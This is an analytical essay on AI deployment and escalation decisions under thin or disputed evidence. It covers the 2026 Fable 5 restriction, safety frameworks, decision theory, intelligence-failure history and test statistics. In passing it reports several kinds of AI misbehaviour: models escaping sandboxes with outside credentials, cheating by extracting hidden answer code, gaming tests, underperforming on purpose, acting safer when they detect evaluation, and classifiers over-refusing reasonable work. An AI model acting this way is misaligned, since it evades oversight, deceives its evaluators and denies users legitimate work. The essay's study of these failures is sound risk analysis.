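# Deciding on AI deployment and escalation when the information is poor or disputed

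## What is being decided, and in what ways the information is poor

Developers of powerful AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, regularly have to decide whether to release a system or keep it available before anyone knows how dangerous it is. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which had been released three days earlier. Officials had learned of a report on one way to bypass the model's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed what the report showed. The company had 90 minutes to pull the model, according to an unnamed source cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

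Intelligence here means any information that bears on a decision about AI deployment or escalation, whether it comes from a spy agency, a model test or a phone call. Much of the difficulty in governing AI comes from poor intelligence, meaning that there is too little of it, informed people interpret it differently, or its source may mislead.

### Deployment and escalation

A deployment decision is a choice to release, restrict, delay or withdraw an AI system, or to use it inside an organisation or an armed force. Restriction includes many options between full release and none. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The definition includes internal use because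 a model can do damage before it is released to customers. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

An escalation decision is a choice to raise a warning or a response to a higher level. It takes three forms, which differ in who hears the warning and how easily it can be taken back.

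In upward escalation, a tester or engineer takes a worry to someone with more authority in the same organisation. Anthropic committed, in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report possible breaches. A mistaken report wastes some working time and may damage the reporter's standing.

Escalating outward means warning the people in danger or the authorities, and the sender can't control how they interpret the warning. Days before the Fable order, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's newest models with senior officials, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. Some developers now include this step in their written plans. OpenAI's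 *Frontier Governance Framework* has a heading for external reporting, next to those for detecting and investigating safety incidents.

Escalation between states means answering a threat with a stronger measure. A government that believes a rival is about to deploy an AI system of great military value might protest, tighten its controls on chip exports or prepare a cyberattack on the rival's data centres. Such moves are the hardest to undo because the rival will respond, and may do so on information as poor as that behind the first move.

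### Thin, contested and unreliable information

Information is thin when there is little of it. On the evening of the Fable order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had given no specific details of the security concern and that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence. This is one party's account, and officials may have known more than they shared, in which case the information was thinner for the company than for the government.

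Information is contested when informed people read the same material differently. IBTimes UK reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in calls with senior officials that Amazon's researchers had found a narrow bypass and had not broken the model's safeguards as a whole. A fuller report might not have ended the argument, because the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of such findings. Anthropic concedes that this leaves developers without a standard for what to fix first and governments without one for when to act.

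Unreliable information can mislead even when it is plentiful and undisputed. Developers often judge a model by benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test questions. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely shared tests. Overfitting tends to make a model look more capable than it is, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Fenkell had an interest in making this point, since he was presenting a rival set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale had kept out of circulation, but the mechanism is real. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also distort results by changing how the model behaves, which can make it look safer than it is.

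Different defects in the information need different remedies. More testing helps when there is too little information, but it does little to settle a dispute about what a result means, and repeating a misleading test only makes people more confident in the wrong conclusion. The defects often occur together, and a decision-maker may not know which ones are present.

The information is poor partly because of the subject itself. Nuclear engineers can estimate risks from the historical failure rates of components, but estimates for advanced AI are mostly qualitative, and even the numerical ones often rest on expert opinion, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an association of AI developers, but independent researchers broadly agree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026)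 finds a lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the pace of technical change.

### False alarms and misses

A decision-maker can act against a danger that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to act against a real one (a miss). Unless the information improves, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other.

The trade-off is easiest to see in a single request to a model. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful. The company deliberately set them to block some requests it believed to be harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and it acknowledges that users find the model refuses reasonable work as a result. When the company retrained a classifier after the June order, the new version flagged more harmless programming requests than the old one. Only a better classifier,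 and therefore better information, can reduce both kinds of error.

When the decision covers a whole model, false alarms and misses harm different people. A false alarm deprives users of a product, including those who were using it for defence, and the developer of income. It also affects bystanders. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, complained to Reuters that the Fable order barred even Canadians and Britons employed at Anthropic from their research, The Straits Times reported. A miss mostly harms those who had no part in the decision, such as a hospital whose records an attacker locks with a model's help.

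A developer bears much of the harm from its own false alarms but only part of the harm from its misses. A government can face the opposite incentive, because a company and its customers bear most of the harm from an unnecessary ban, while the public will blame officials for an attack they could have prevented. Neither party's incentives match the interests of everyone affected, which is an argument against letting either make the final decision alone.

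It is often hard to tell afterwards which error someone made. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can observe the harm it would have done, so a necessary withdrawal and an unnecessary one can look alike. Misses are easier to recognise when the damage is large and traceable, but a danger that happened not to materialise leaves little evidence.

### Settling the matter in advance

Developers have tried to make some of these choices in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine used capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight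 set conditions for halting development.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a person with basic relevant training meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" threshold, which covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, the safeguards must also be in place during development. Such rules are if-then commitments, or promises to take a given measure if a given capability or event appears. The "High" rule is worded as a firm promise, but applying it depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful" help, and two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a set of test results meets that standard.

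A model that passes a threshold can still be released. The Frontier Model Forum describes two judgements. The first is whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the second is whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further. Developers may support the second judgement with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

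Poor information can stall the process at the first judgement. Precautionary activation allows the developer to proceed by applying the safeguards for a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it, even if it has not shown that the model has. Suppose a model does nearly as well on a biology test as the threshold requires, and the testers suspect they have not drawn out its full ability. The developer can keep testing for months, release the model with ordinary safeguards, or release it with the safeguards for the threshold. If it chooses the last option, the developer accepts a probable false alarm with limited consequences to avoid missing a model that has crossed the threshold.

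Outsiders learn about most of this from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Practice varies between organisations, and Ziosi and colleagues note that most do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses the overall risk and gives its reasons for going ahead. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes these reports in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

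Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, make it uncertain how well those safeguards work. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock behaviour that was probably harmless anyway, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, the discovery of a jailbreak is weak evidence on its own, and a decision-maker needs to know which kind it is.

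### Reversal and drift

Decisions made on poor information tend not to last. They can be reversed, meaning explicitly undone. The US government reversed itself on Fable 5 within three weeks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the change (Fortune, 2026). Decisions can also drift, meaning that a standard gradually loosens, in practice or on paper, through steps that each look small.

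A developer's choice of baseline can let risk drift upward. The developer can measure a new model's risk against a fixed historical standard, or measure only the risk it adds to what is already on the market. Under the second method, each new model may add a little risk, pass, and become part of the baseline for the next. After several rounds, the total risk may be well above what the developer would have accepted at the outset. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", though it points out that a fixed standard can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

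New evidence can justify either a reversal or drift. Officials who restrict a model and release it two weeks later may have been right both times, if tests in between showed the danger to be smaller or the developer fixed the fault. If a threshold that a company set with little data turns out to be needlessly strict, relaxing it gradually is a sensible way to learn. A review of either kind of change should check whether anyone can name the evidence behind it. A reversal at least has a date and a responsible person to ask. Drift is harder to audit because each step may seem too small to need a justification, and no one may ever have decided on the total change.

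### Who decides

In a company, evaluators usually test the model, and safety staff interpret the results and propose safeguards. Executives, who are further from the evidence and answer for the company's revenue, then decide under some degree of supervision by the board. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group uses reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

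Some rules require approval at a higher level. According to GovAI, if Anthropic's case for proceeding rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to the existing risk, the decision needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. Such arrangements are also liable to change. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The company was also preparing another version of its framework that month, eWeek reported.

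Governments also divide the work, with small institutes doing the technical testing and ministries deciding whether to act on the findings. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The American institute has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The Fable order was an export control, and a bureau of the Commerce Department oversees export controls.

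Heads of government and their staff have authority over the ministries, and in Washington they are now closer to the people who test AI models. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where an official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. ABC News reported that critics told the Associated Press political staff might now alter or mute the institute's findings, while others expected the institute to gain influence and perhaps money. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because by November the institute had stopped publishing its research, and in September the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised the month before, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains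 hidden*.

### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on how such decisions go and what might improve them. Theory can show when acting on a weak signal is worthwhile, given probabilities and losses that for AI are largely guesses. Tests examine the models directly, but under conditions that may differ from real use. Case records describe what developers and governments did, often in accounts by parties with something to defend. Incident investigations are more thorough but cover only the failures that became known. Policy documents record what an organisation promised. For relations between states, there are mathematical models, whose conclusions depend on their assumptions, and war games, whose players face no real consequences. Controlled experiments and forecasting records provide the firmest evidence on human judgement, but mostly from questions that have little to do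 with AI. The procedures proposed for AI decisions draw on all of these sources, and few have much of a track record in AI.

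## Theory: when to act on weak evidence, and why organisations misread it

### A threshold for acting

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a simple rule for acting on weak evidence. Let p be the probability that an AI system will cause serious harm if its developer releases it. Let L be the loss that restricting the system would avoid if the danger is real, and C the loss that restricting it causes whether or not the danger is real. Releasing the system has an expected loss of p × L, while restricting it has a loss of C. Restriction therefore has the lower expected loss when p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C/L.

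The ratio C/L is the threshold that the probability of harm must exceed to justify restriction. When the possible loss is far larger than the cost of restriction, the threshold is low, and a decision-maker can have good reason to act against a danger that probably does not exist. For example, if restriction cost 1 unit and the harm would cost 100, the threshold would be 1 per cent.

Suppose that, before any testing, experts expect 2 per cent of models like this one to be dangerous. The developer runs a test with a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it clears 90 of every 100 harmless models and wrongly flags the other ten. If the model passes, whether the developer should release it depends on the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models that it detects. Of 10,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are harmless, and the test clears 8,820 of the harmless ones. With a sensitivity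 of 70 per cent, it also clears 60 dangerous models, so about 0.7 per cent of the models that pass are dangerous, and the developer should release. With a sensitivity of 40 per cent, it clears 120 dangerous models, the share rises to about 1.3 per cent, and the developer should restrict. The decision changes at a sensitivity of about 55 per cent, where about 1 per cent of the models that pass are dangerous.

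Two people can agree on the stakes, the initial estimate and the test result, and still disagree about release because they disagree about how good the test is. Better information about the test would settle their argument, even if it sounds like a clash between a cautious temperament and a bold one. It would not settle a dispute over values. Someone who puts the loss at 200 has a bar of 0.5 per cent and would restrict the model on either view of the test, while someone who puts it at 50 has a bar of 2 per cent and would release it on either view. In real cases, if the parties are arguing about the evidence, news about what a test can detect should move them. If they hold their positions whatever they learn about the test, they probably differ over the stakes, or over who would bear the loss.

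A sound rule can produce many false alarms, so a run of them is not in itself a sign of bad judgement. In the same example, with a sensitivity of 70 per cent, the test flags 140 dangerous models and 980 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a one-in-eight chance of being dangerous. That is far above the threshold for restricting it, so the developer should restrict every flagged model, even though seven in eight will be harmless.

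The rule works only if C and L are estimated well. A developer that bears the whole cost of restriction but only a tenth of the loss will act as though the bar were 10 per cent if it considers only its own interests. If someone puts no limit on the loss, the bar falls to zero, and any suspicion justifies restricting any system. A usable estimate of L therefore has to be finite, and C has to include any dangers the restriction creates, such as leaving defenders without a tool that attackers can get elsewhere.

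### Waiting for better information

A developer can also postpone the choice, which can be better than either releasing the model now or restricting it permanently. For the model that passed the more sensitive test, the expected loss is 0.68 from release and 1 from permanent restriction. Suppose that a few weeks' delay adds a loss of 0.1 and allows a second test, as good as the first and independent of it, so that the two do not tend to miss the same models. If the developer releases the model when it passes and restricts it when it fails, the expected loss falls to about 0.41. Of this, 0.1 comes from the delay, another 0.1 from restrictions (mostly unnecessary), and 0.2 from dangerous models that pass both tests.

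Economists call this benefit option value, and it is largest when a mistake is irreversible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it. If the developer could do so after a tenth of the harm had occurred, releasing the model and monitoring it would have an expected loss of about 0.07, much less than waiting for the second test. The same evidence can therefore justify offering a model as a hosted service while refusing to publish its parameters.

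Waiting is useful only if the information arrives and could change the decision. Some information comes only from use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. A rival's progress can also make delay more harmful, a problem studied in formal models of AI races. Restrictions can be hard to undo as well, because agencies and companies build their work around them. Giving a restriction an expiry date keeps more options open.

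### Deciding without an agreed probability

All of this assumes a value for p, and many experts doubt that anyone has one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development took a similar view of AI progress up to 2030, describing futures from a plateau to rapid acceleration but declining to attach probabilities to them.

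Minimax regret is a decision method that needs no probabilities. For each option and each possible future, the decision-maker works out the regret, which is how much worse the option turns out than the best option for that future. They then pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table below extends the invented case with a middle option, release with safeguards that reduce the payoff by 0.2 and prevent 80 per cent of the loss, and a third future, in which defenders badly need the model.

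| Option | Regret if the model is harmless | Regret if it is dangerous | Regret if defenders need it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release freely | 0 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.2 | 19.2 | 30 | 30 |
| Withhold | 1 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

With only the first two futures, withholding is clearly the best choice because its largest regret is 1. Adding the third makes withholding the worst choice and release with safeguards the best. The method avoids probabilities, but its result depends on which futures people include. A one-in-a-million future has the same weight as a likely one, so anyone who gets a sufficiently terrible scenario onto the list can decide the outcome.

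Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision-making for long-term problems such as climate and water policy, where planners face the same difficulty. The analyst starts with a candidate plan, simulates it under very many possible futures, and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The analyst then revises the plan to cope with those conditions and tests it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in most of the futures, even if another plan would do better in any one of them. People consider probabilities late, if at all, when they ask whether the conditions that make the plan fail are likely enough to matter.

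In the invented case, release with safeguards has the lowest expected loss of the three options for any probability of danger between 0.25 and 4 per cent. The two people who disagreed about the test put the probability at 0.7 and 1.3 per cent, so both can accept this option without settling their argument. The plan fails if the safeguards are much weaker than hoped. At the 1.3 per cent estimate, withholding the model would be better unless the safeguards prevent at least about 40 per cent of the loss. The two people can then investigate the narrower question of how easily users can get past the safeguards. Precautionary activation has much the same logic, and its success depends on the same question.

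Xavier applies this thinking to governments' own use of AI, proposing that public bodies adopt arrangements that remain workable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. They would define in advance which capabilities or incidents automatically trigger tighter access or suspension, and review the whole arrangement every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework.

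### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding whether to regulate AI face all these difficulties at once, a position Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Researchers have solid data on some dangers, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for dangers from future capabilities they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

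A government that waits could end up with worse evidence about a more capable model, although people who argue for waiting usually assume that evidence improves with time. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

The threshold rule makes the dilemma less severe in one respect, because nobody needs conclusive evidence to justify a measure that imposes little burden and guards against a large loss. Several developers took such a measure in 2025, when they used precautionary activation for new models that might have helped novices make biological weapons. The harder part is judging whether a measure would work. L is the loss that a restriction would avoid, so L is zero if the restriction is ineffective, and proof that a risk exists does not show that a particular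 law would reduce it.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Much of the argument about how strong the evidence should be began with SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The paper *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which came out the same month as the veto, argues that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because major legislation that misunderstands a risk can do more harm than good.

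Their position is strongest for laws that are hard to repeal and whose targets nobody yet knows how to define. Bommasani and colleagues cite American and European rules that applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and say no solid evidence supported the thresholds. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also propose a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could then agree on what to do if it does.

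Casper and colleagues reply that existing evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had arisen. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, since the documents could be used against them in court. If the people who could produce the evidence have reasons not to, a rule that forbids action until the evidence exists can block action indefinitely. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation for decades.

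Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures and count nine that the European Union had fully in place in February 2025, while the United States had one.

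They also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article did not originally disclose this. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show where the argument goes wrong. The two groups also agree on more than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues recommend more transparency and think a registry of capable models might help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers, has since gone further in this direction by asking policymakers to establish reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

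It is still disputed whether governments should first study which models and companies to cover, or start with rough criteria and correct them later. The threshold rule supports Casper and colleagues on this point. If a badly drawn reporting duty creates unnecessary paperwork for some firms, C is small and weak evidence is enough to justify the duty. However, they call this burden practically negligible without measuring it. Their argument is also little help to an official deciding whether to pull a model from the market on a disputed report, since such an order is substantive. Bommasani and colleagues do not settle that case either. An order that officials can lift within weeks commits a government to much less than a statute does, and they never define how committal a policy has to be before the high standard applies.

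Both positions can be checked against case records. If Casper and colleagues are right, governments without reporting rules will tend to learn of dangers by accident, from a company's competitors or from the press, and will have little information with which to verify what they hear. If Bommasani and colleagues are right, officials who adopt measures on thin evidence will often aim them at the wrong target and have to redraw them once they understand the risk.

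### Signals and noise

The threshold rule and related rules concern how to act on evidence once someone has interpreted it correctly. But historians and political scientists who study military and political intelligence failures have found that organisations often misread evidence they already hold.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, but the attack on Hawaii that December still came as a surprise. Wohlstetter explains this by distinguishing signals, the clues that point to the real danger, from noise, the much larger mass of clues that are irrelevant or point elsewhere. Much of what Washington knew in 1941 suggested a Japanese attack in Southeast Asia or on the Soviet Union. The army commander in Hawaii took a warning from Washington as a reason to guard against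 sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together, which made them easier to bomb. After the attack the signals were easy to pick out, because everyone knew which danger they pointed to.

Collecting more information does not solve this problem and may make it worse, since the noise grows along with the signals. If Wohlstetter's explanation holds for an AI incident in which a warning came late, investigators should find that someone in the organisation had the crucial clue in time, which is easy to check. It is harder to check whether noise obscured that clue, because investigators must count the similar clues that came to nothing. An investigator who reports one ignored message without saying how many similar ones the same people received that month has not shown that anyone should have spotted it.

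### Why remedies create new failures

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argues that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, people's judgements are ambivalent, and the reforms an organisation adopts after one failure waste away before the next. He says, in a passage quoted in Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*, that the crucial mistakes are seldom made by collectors of information, occasionally by analysts, and most often by the decision-makers who use the analysis. Part of the trouble is that decision-makers have too little time to read. When Betts worked briefly as a junior staff member of the US National Security Council, he never managed to read all the analysis relevant to his job, and the people he served had even less time.

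His most useful argument is that each remedy has a drawback, often that it causes the opposite failure. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. Before the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the failure came largely from giving more weight to finished assessments that played down the possibility of war than to warning signs. A rule that tells leaders to trust the analysts would have helped in 1974 and made matters worse in 1973.

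False alarms can make later warnings less persuasive. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it would that October, but no attack came. David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility by being wrong in May, and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. When he was right in October, he could not persuade his colleagues. People who correctly predict an attack can also look foolish if the enemy calls it off because the defender has mobilised.

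Forecasters can also be tempted to do the opposite and predict that nothing will happen. Betts repeats a story about an official in the British Foreign Office's research department who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and said he had been wrong only twice. His forecasts were right in over 95 per cent of years but missed both wars, so a decision-maker has to judge a warning system by the losses it prevents as well as by its accuracy.

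Organisational reforms have similar problems. Having rival advocates argue before a leader strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and a leader who is not an expert struggles to choose between experts who disagree. American intelligence agencies tried to set up formal devil's advocates after the 1973 war, according to the CIA's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, but colleagues can easily discount someone whose job is to disagree. Betts objects that centres that pool analysis from several agencies reduce competition between those agencies, according to a CIA review of his later book *Enemies of Intelligence*. Many of the reforms proposed in Israel after 1973, such as a central evaluation unit and more independence for civilian intelligence, already had American counterparts, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

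Betts's central claim, that some failures are inevitable, is hard to refute because every new failure appears to confirm it. Even if he is right, the number of failures could still fall. His more specific claims are easier to test. If they are correct, an organisation would be slower to act on the next warning after a conspicuous false alarm, and quicker after a conspicuous miss, even if the new evidence is no better or worse than the old. Procedures that a developer or government adopts after a scare would weaken within a few years. Part of that weakening may be what sociologists call normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. Executives and officials would also make most of the decisive errors, and testers and analysts fewer.

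### Wrong estimates and unreasonable ones

People usually call it an intelligence failure when events contradict an estimate. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) distinguishes this from doing less well than one could reasonably expect with the information available. An estimate can be wrong without being a failure in this second sense, because the most reasonable inference from poor evidence is sometimes false. In the invented case above, a developer that releases a model after a clean result on the more sensitive test has decided well, even if the model is one of the 60 dangerous ones that pass. A developer that releases a harmless model without ever asking how sensitive its test is has decided badly, and will probably never find out.

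Jervis examines two American intelligence failures, the CIA's slowness to see that the Shah of Iran might fall in 1979 and the belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. He finds that in both cases analysts left crucial assumptions unexamined, did not ask what evidence they should expect to see if they were right, and ignored what the absence of that evidence might mean. But he concludes that better analysis would have made the estimates less certain without reversing them. The Hudson Institute's review *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* also places the Iraq failure in the certainty of the estimate, which the CIA director George Tenet called a "slam dunk". The economist Charles Wolf, in *Looking Backward and Forward*, argues that failing to find the weapons would not show that the estimate of their probability had been wrong. That is true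 of any single estimate, but the argument would excuse every error if analysts never checked a series of their estimates against what happened.

Expectations explain much of the overconfidence. Jervis argues that people, including intelligence officers, see in the evidence what they expect and need to see. The risk of deception makes this worse, because an analyst who knows that the other side can hide things may take missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Evaluation awareness creates the same problem in AI testing. A tester who suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises the test can dismiss any clean result but still count a bad result against the model. If both outcomes would confirm the suspicion, the test provides no information about it, and the tester needs a different test.

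Jervis's account implies that how people interpret a disputed test or report depends more on what they already believed than on the details of the document. It also implies that a careful review of a bad decision will often find that the right procedure would have led to the same choice, but with more doubt. Jervis acknowledges that because he studied only failures, he cannot show that the same habits of thought are less common when intelligence succeeds. The same caution applies to AI incidents, since investigators rarely examine warnings that people handled well.

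### Pressure to fit the policy

Jervis doesn't think the Iraq failure happened mainly because analysts told the White House what it wanted to hear, though many people prefer that simpler explanation. A reply to him in The New York Review of Books argues that the mistakes show it is correct, because the analysts were wrong on every point and every error strengthened the case for war that the White House had demanded. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) summarises a different view from Paul Pillar, a former American intelligence officer. He faults President Bush's case for invasion for ignoring the agencies' conclusion that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States unless it invaded.

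Leaders can put pressure on analysts without ordering them to change a report. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a summary of Jervis's views in The Wilson Quarterly, says that presidents want confident answers because they have to sell their policies to the public and because it is hard to live with doubt about decisions that lead to deaths. Analysts who learn that nobody welcomes their doubts may stop expressing them. An AI company's executives have similar reasons to prefer a clear finding that a model is safe enough to release.

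One way to test whether interests distorted a judgement is to compare organisations that had similar evidence but different interests. This is a better test than the direction of the errors, because a strong expectation shared by analysts would also push every mistake the same way. Jervis and his critic disagree about this comparison in the case of Iraq. Jervis says that governments which opposed the war, including those of Germany and France, also believed that Iraq had the weapons. The critic says that they did not, and that Germany had warned the CIA against trusting an important source. For AI, the test would compare a developer, an outside evaluator and a government institute that have examined the same model. If commercial pressure distorts the developer's reading, the developer should judge the model safer than the others do, and the gap should widen when a release date is close or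 a competitor has just released a model. If the differences are unrelated to interests, the more likely causes are prior expectations or the difficulty of the evidence.

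## Test results and measurements: what they can tell a decision-maker

Developers look for dangerous abilities by giving a model tasks and counting how often it succeeds or misbehaves. A bad result is fairly easy to interpret, since a working exploit shows that the model can write one. A clean result is harder to interpret because testers try only a few of the situations the model will encounter in use, they may fail to draw out its full ability, and the model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

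### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs a model n times, independently, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The upper limit of the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

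After a thousand clean runs, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a single failure among them would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 6,300. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product, because a service that handles a million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

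The rule also assumes that the runs resemble real use, and they often don't. If the 30,000 runs are 100 scenarios repeated 300 times each, and the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the test is closer to 100 independent runs, with a limit of 3 per cent. If the software that grades the runs misses half the failures, the limit doubles. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they search for requests that make the model fail. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

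Developers can partly get round this by testing in conditions worse than real ones. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. That fall is too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, at 3.3 per cent, which is about four scenarios. These rates don't show how often a model would escape in ordinary work, where few tasks require it.

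When a model fails a test of what it can do, it may lack the ability, but it may also have underperformed on purpose, or the testers may have used a poor prompt or given it too little time. Collman, Rogero and Brewer work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects advanced AI to end in disaster. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they argue that a test score is a lower limit on ability and that developers treat it as an upper one. They note that prompting models to reason step by step revealed abilities that people had thought the models lacked.

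### Measurements too uncertain to settle a decision

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

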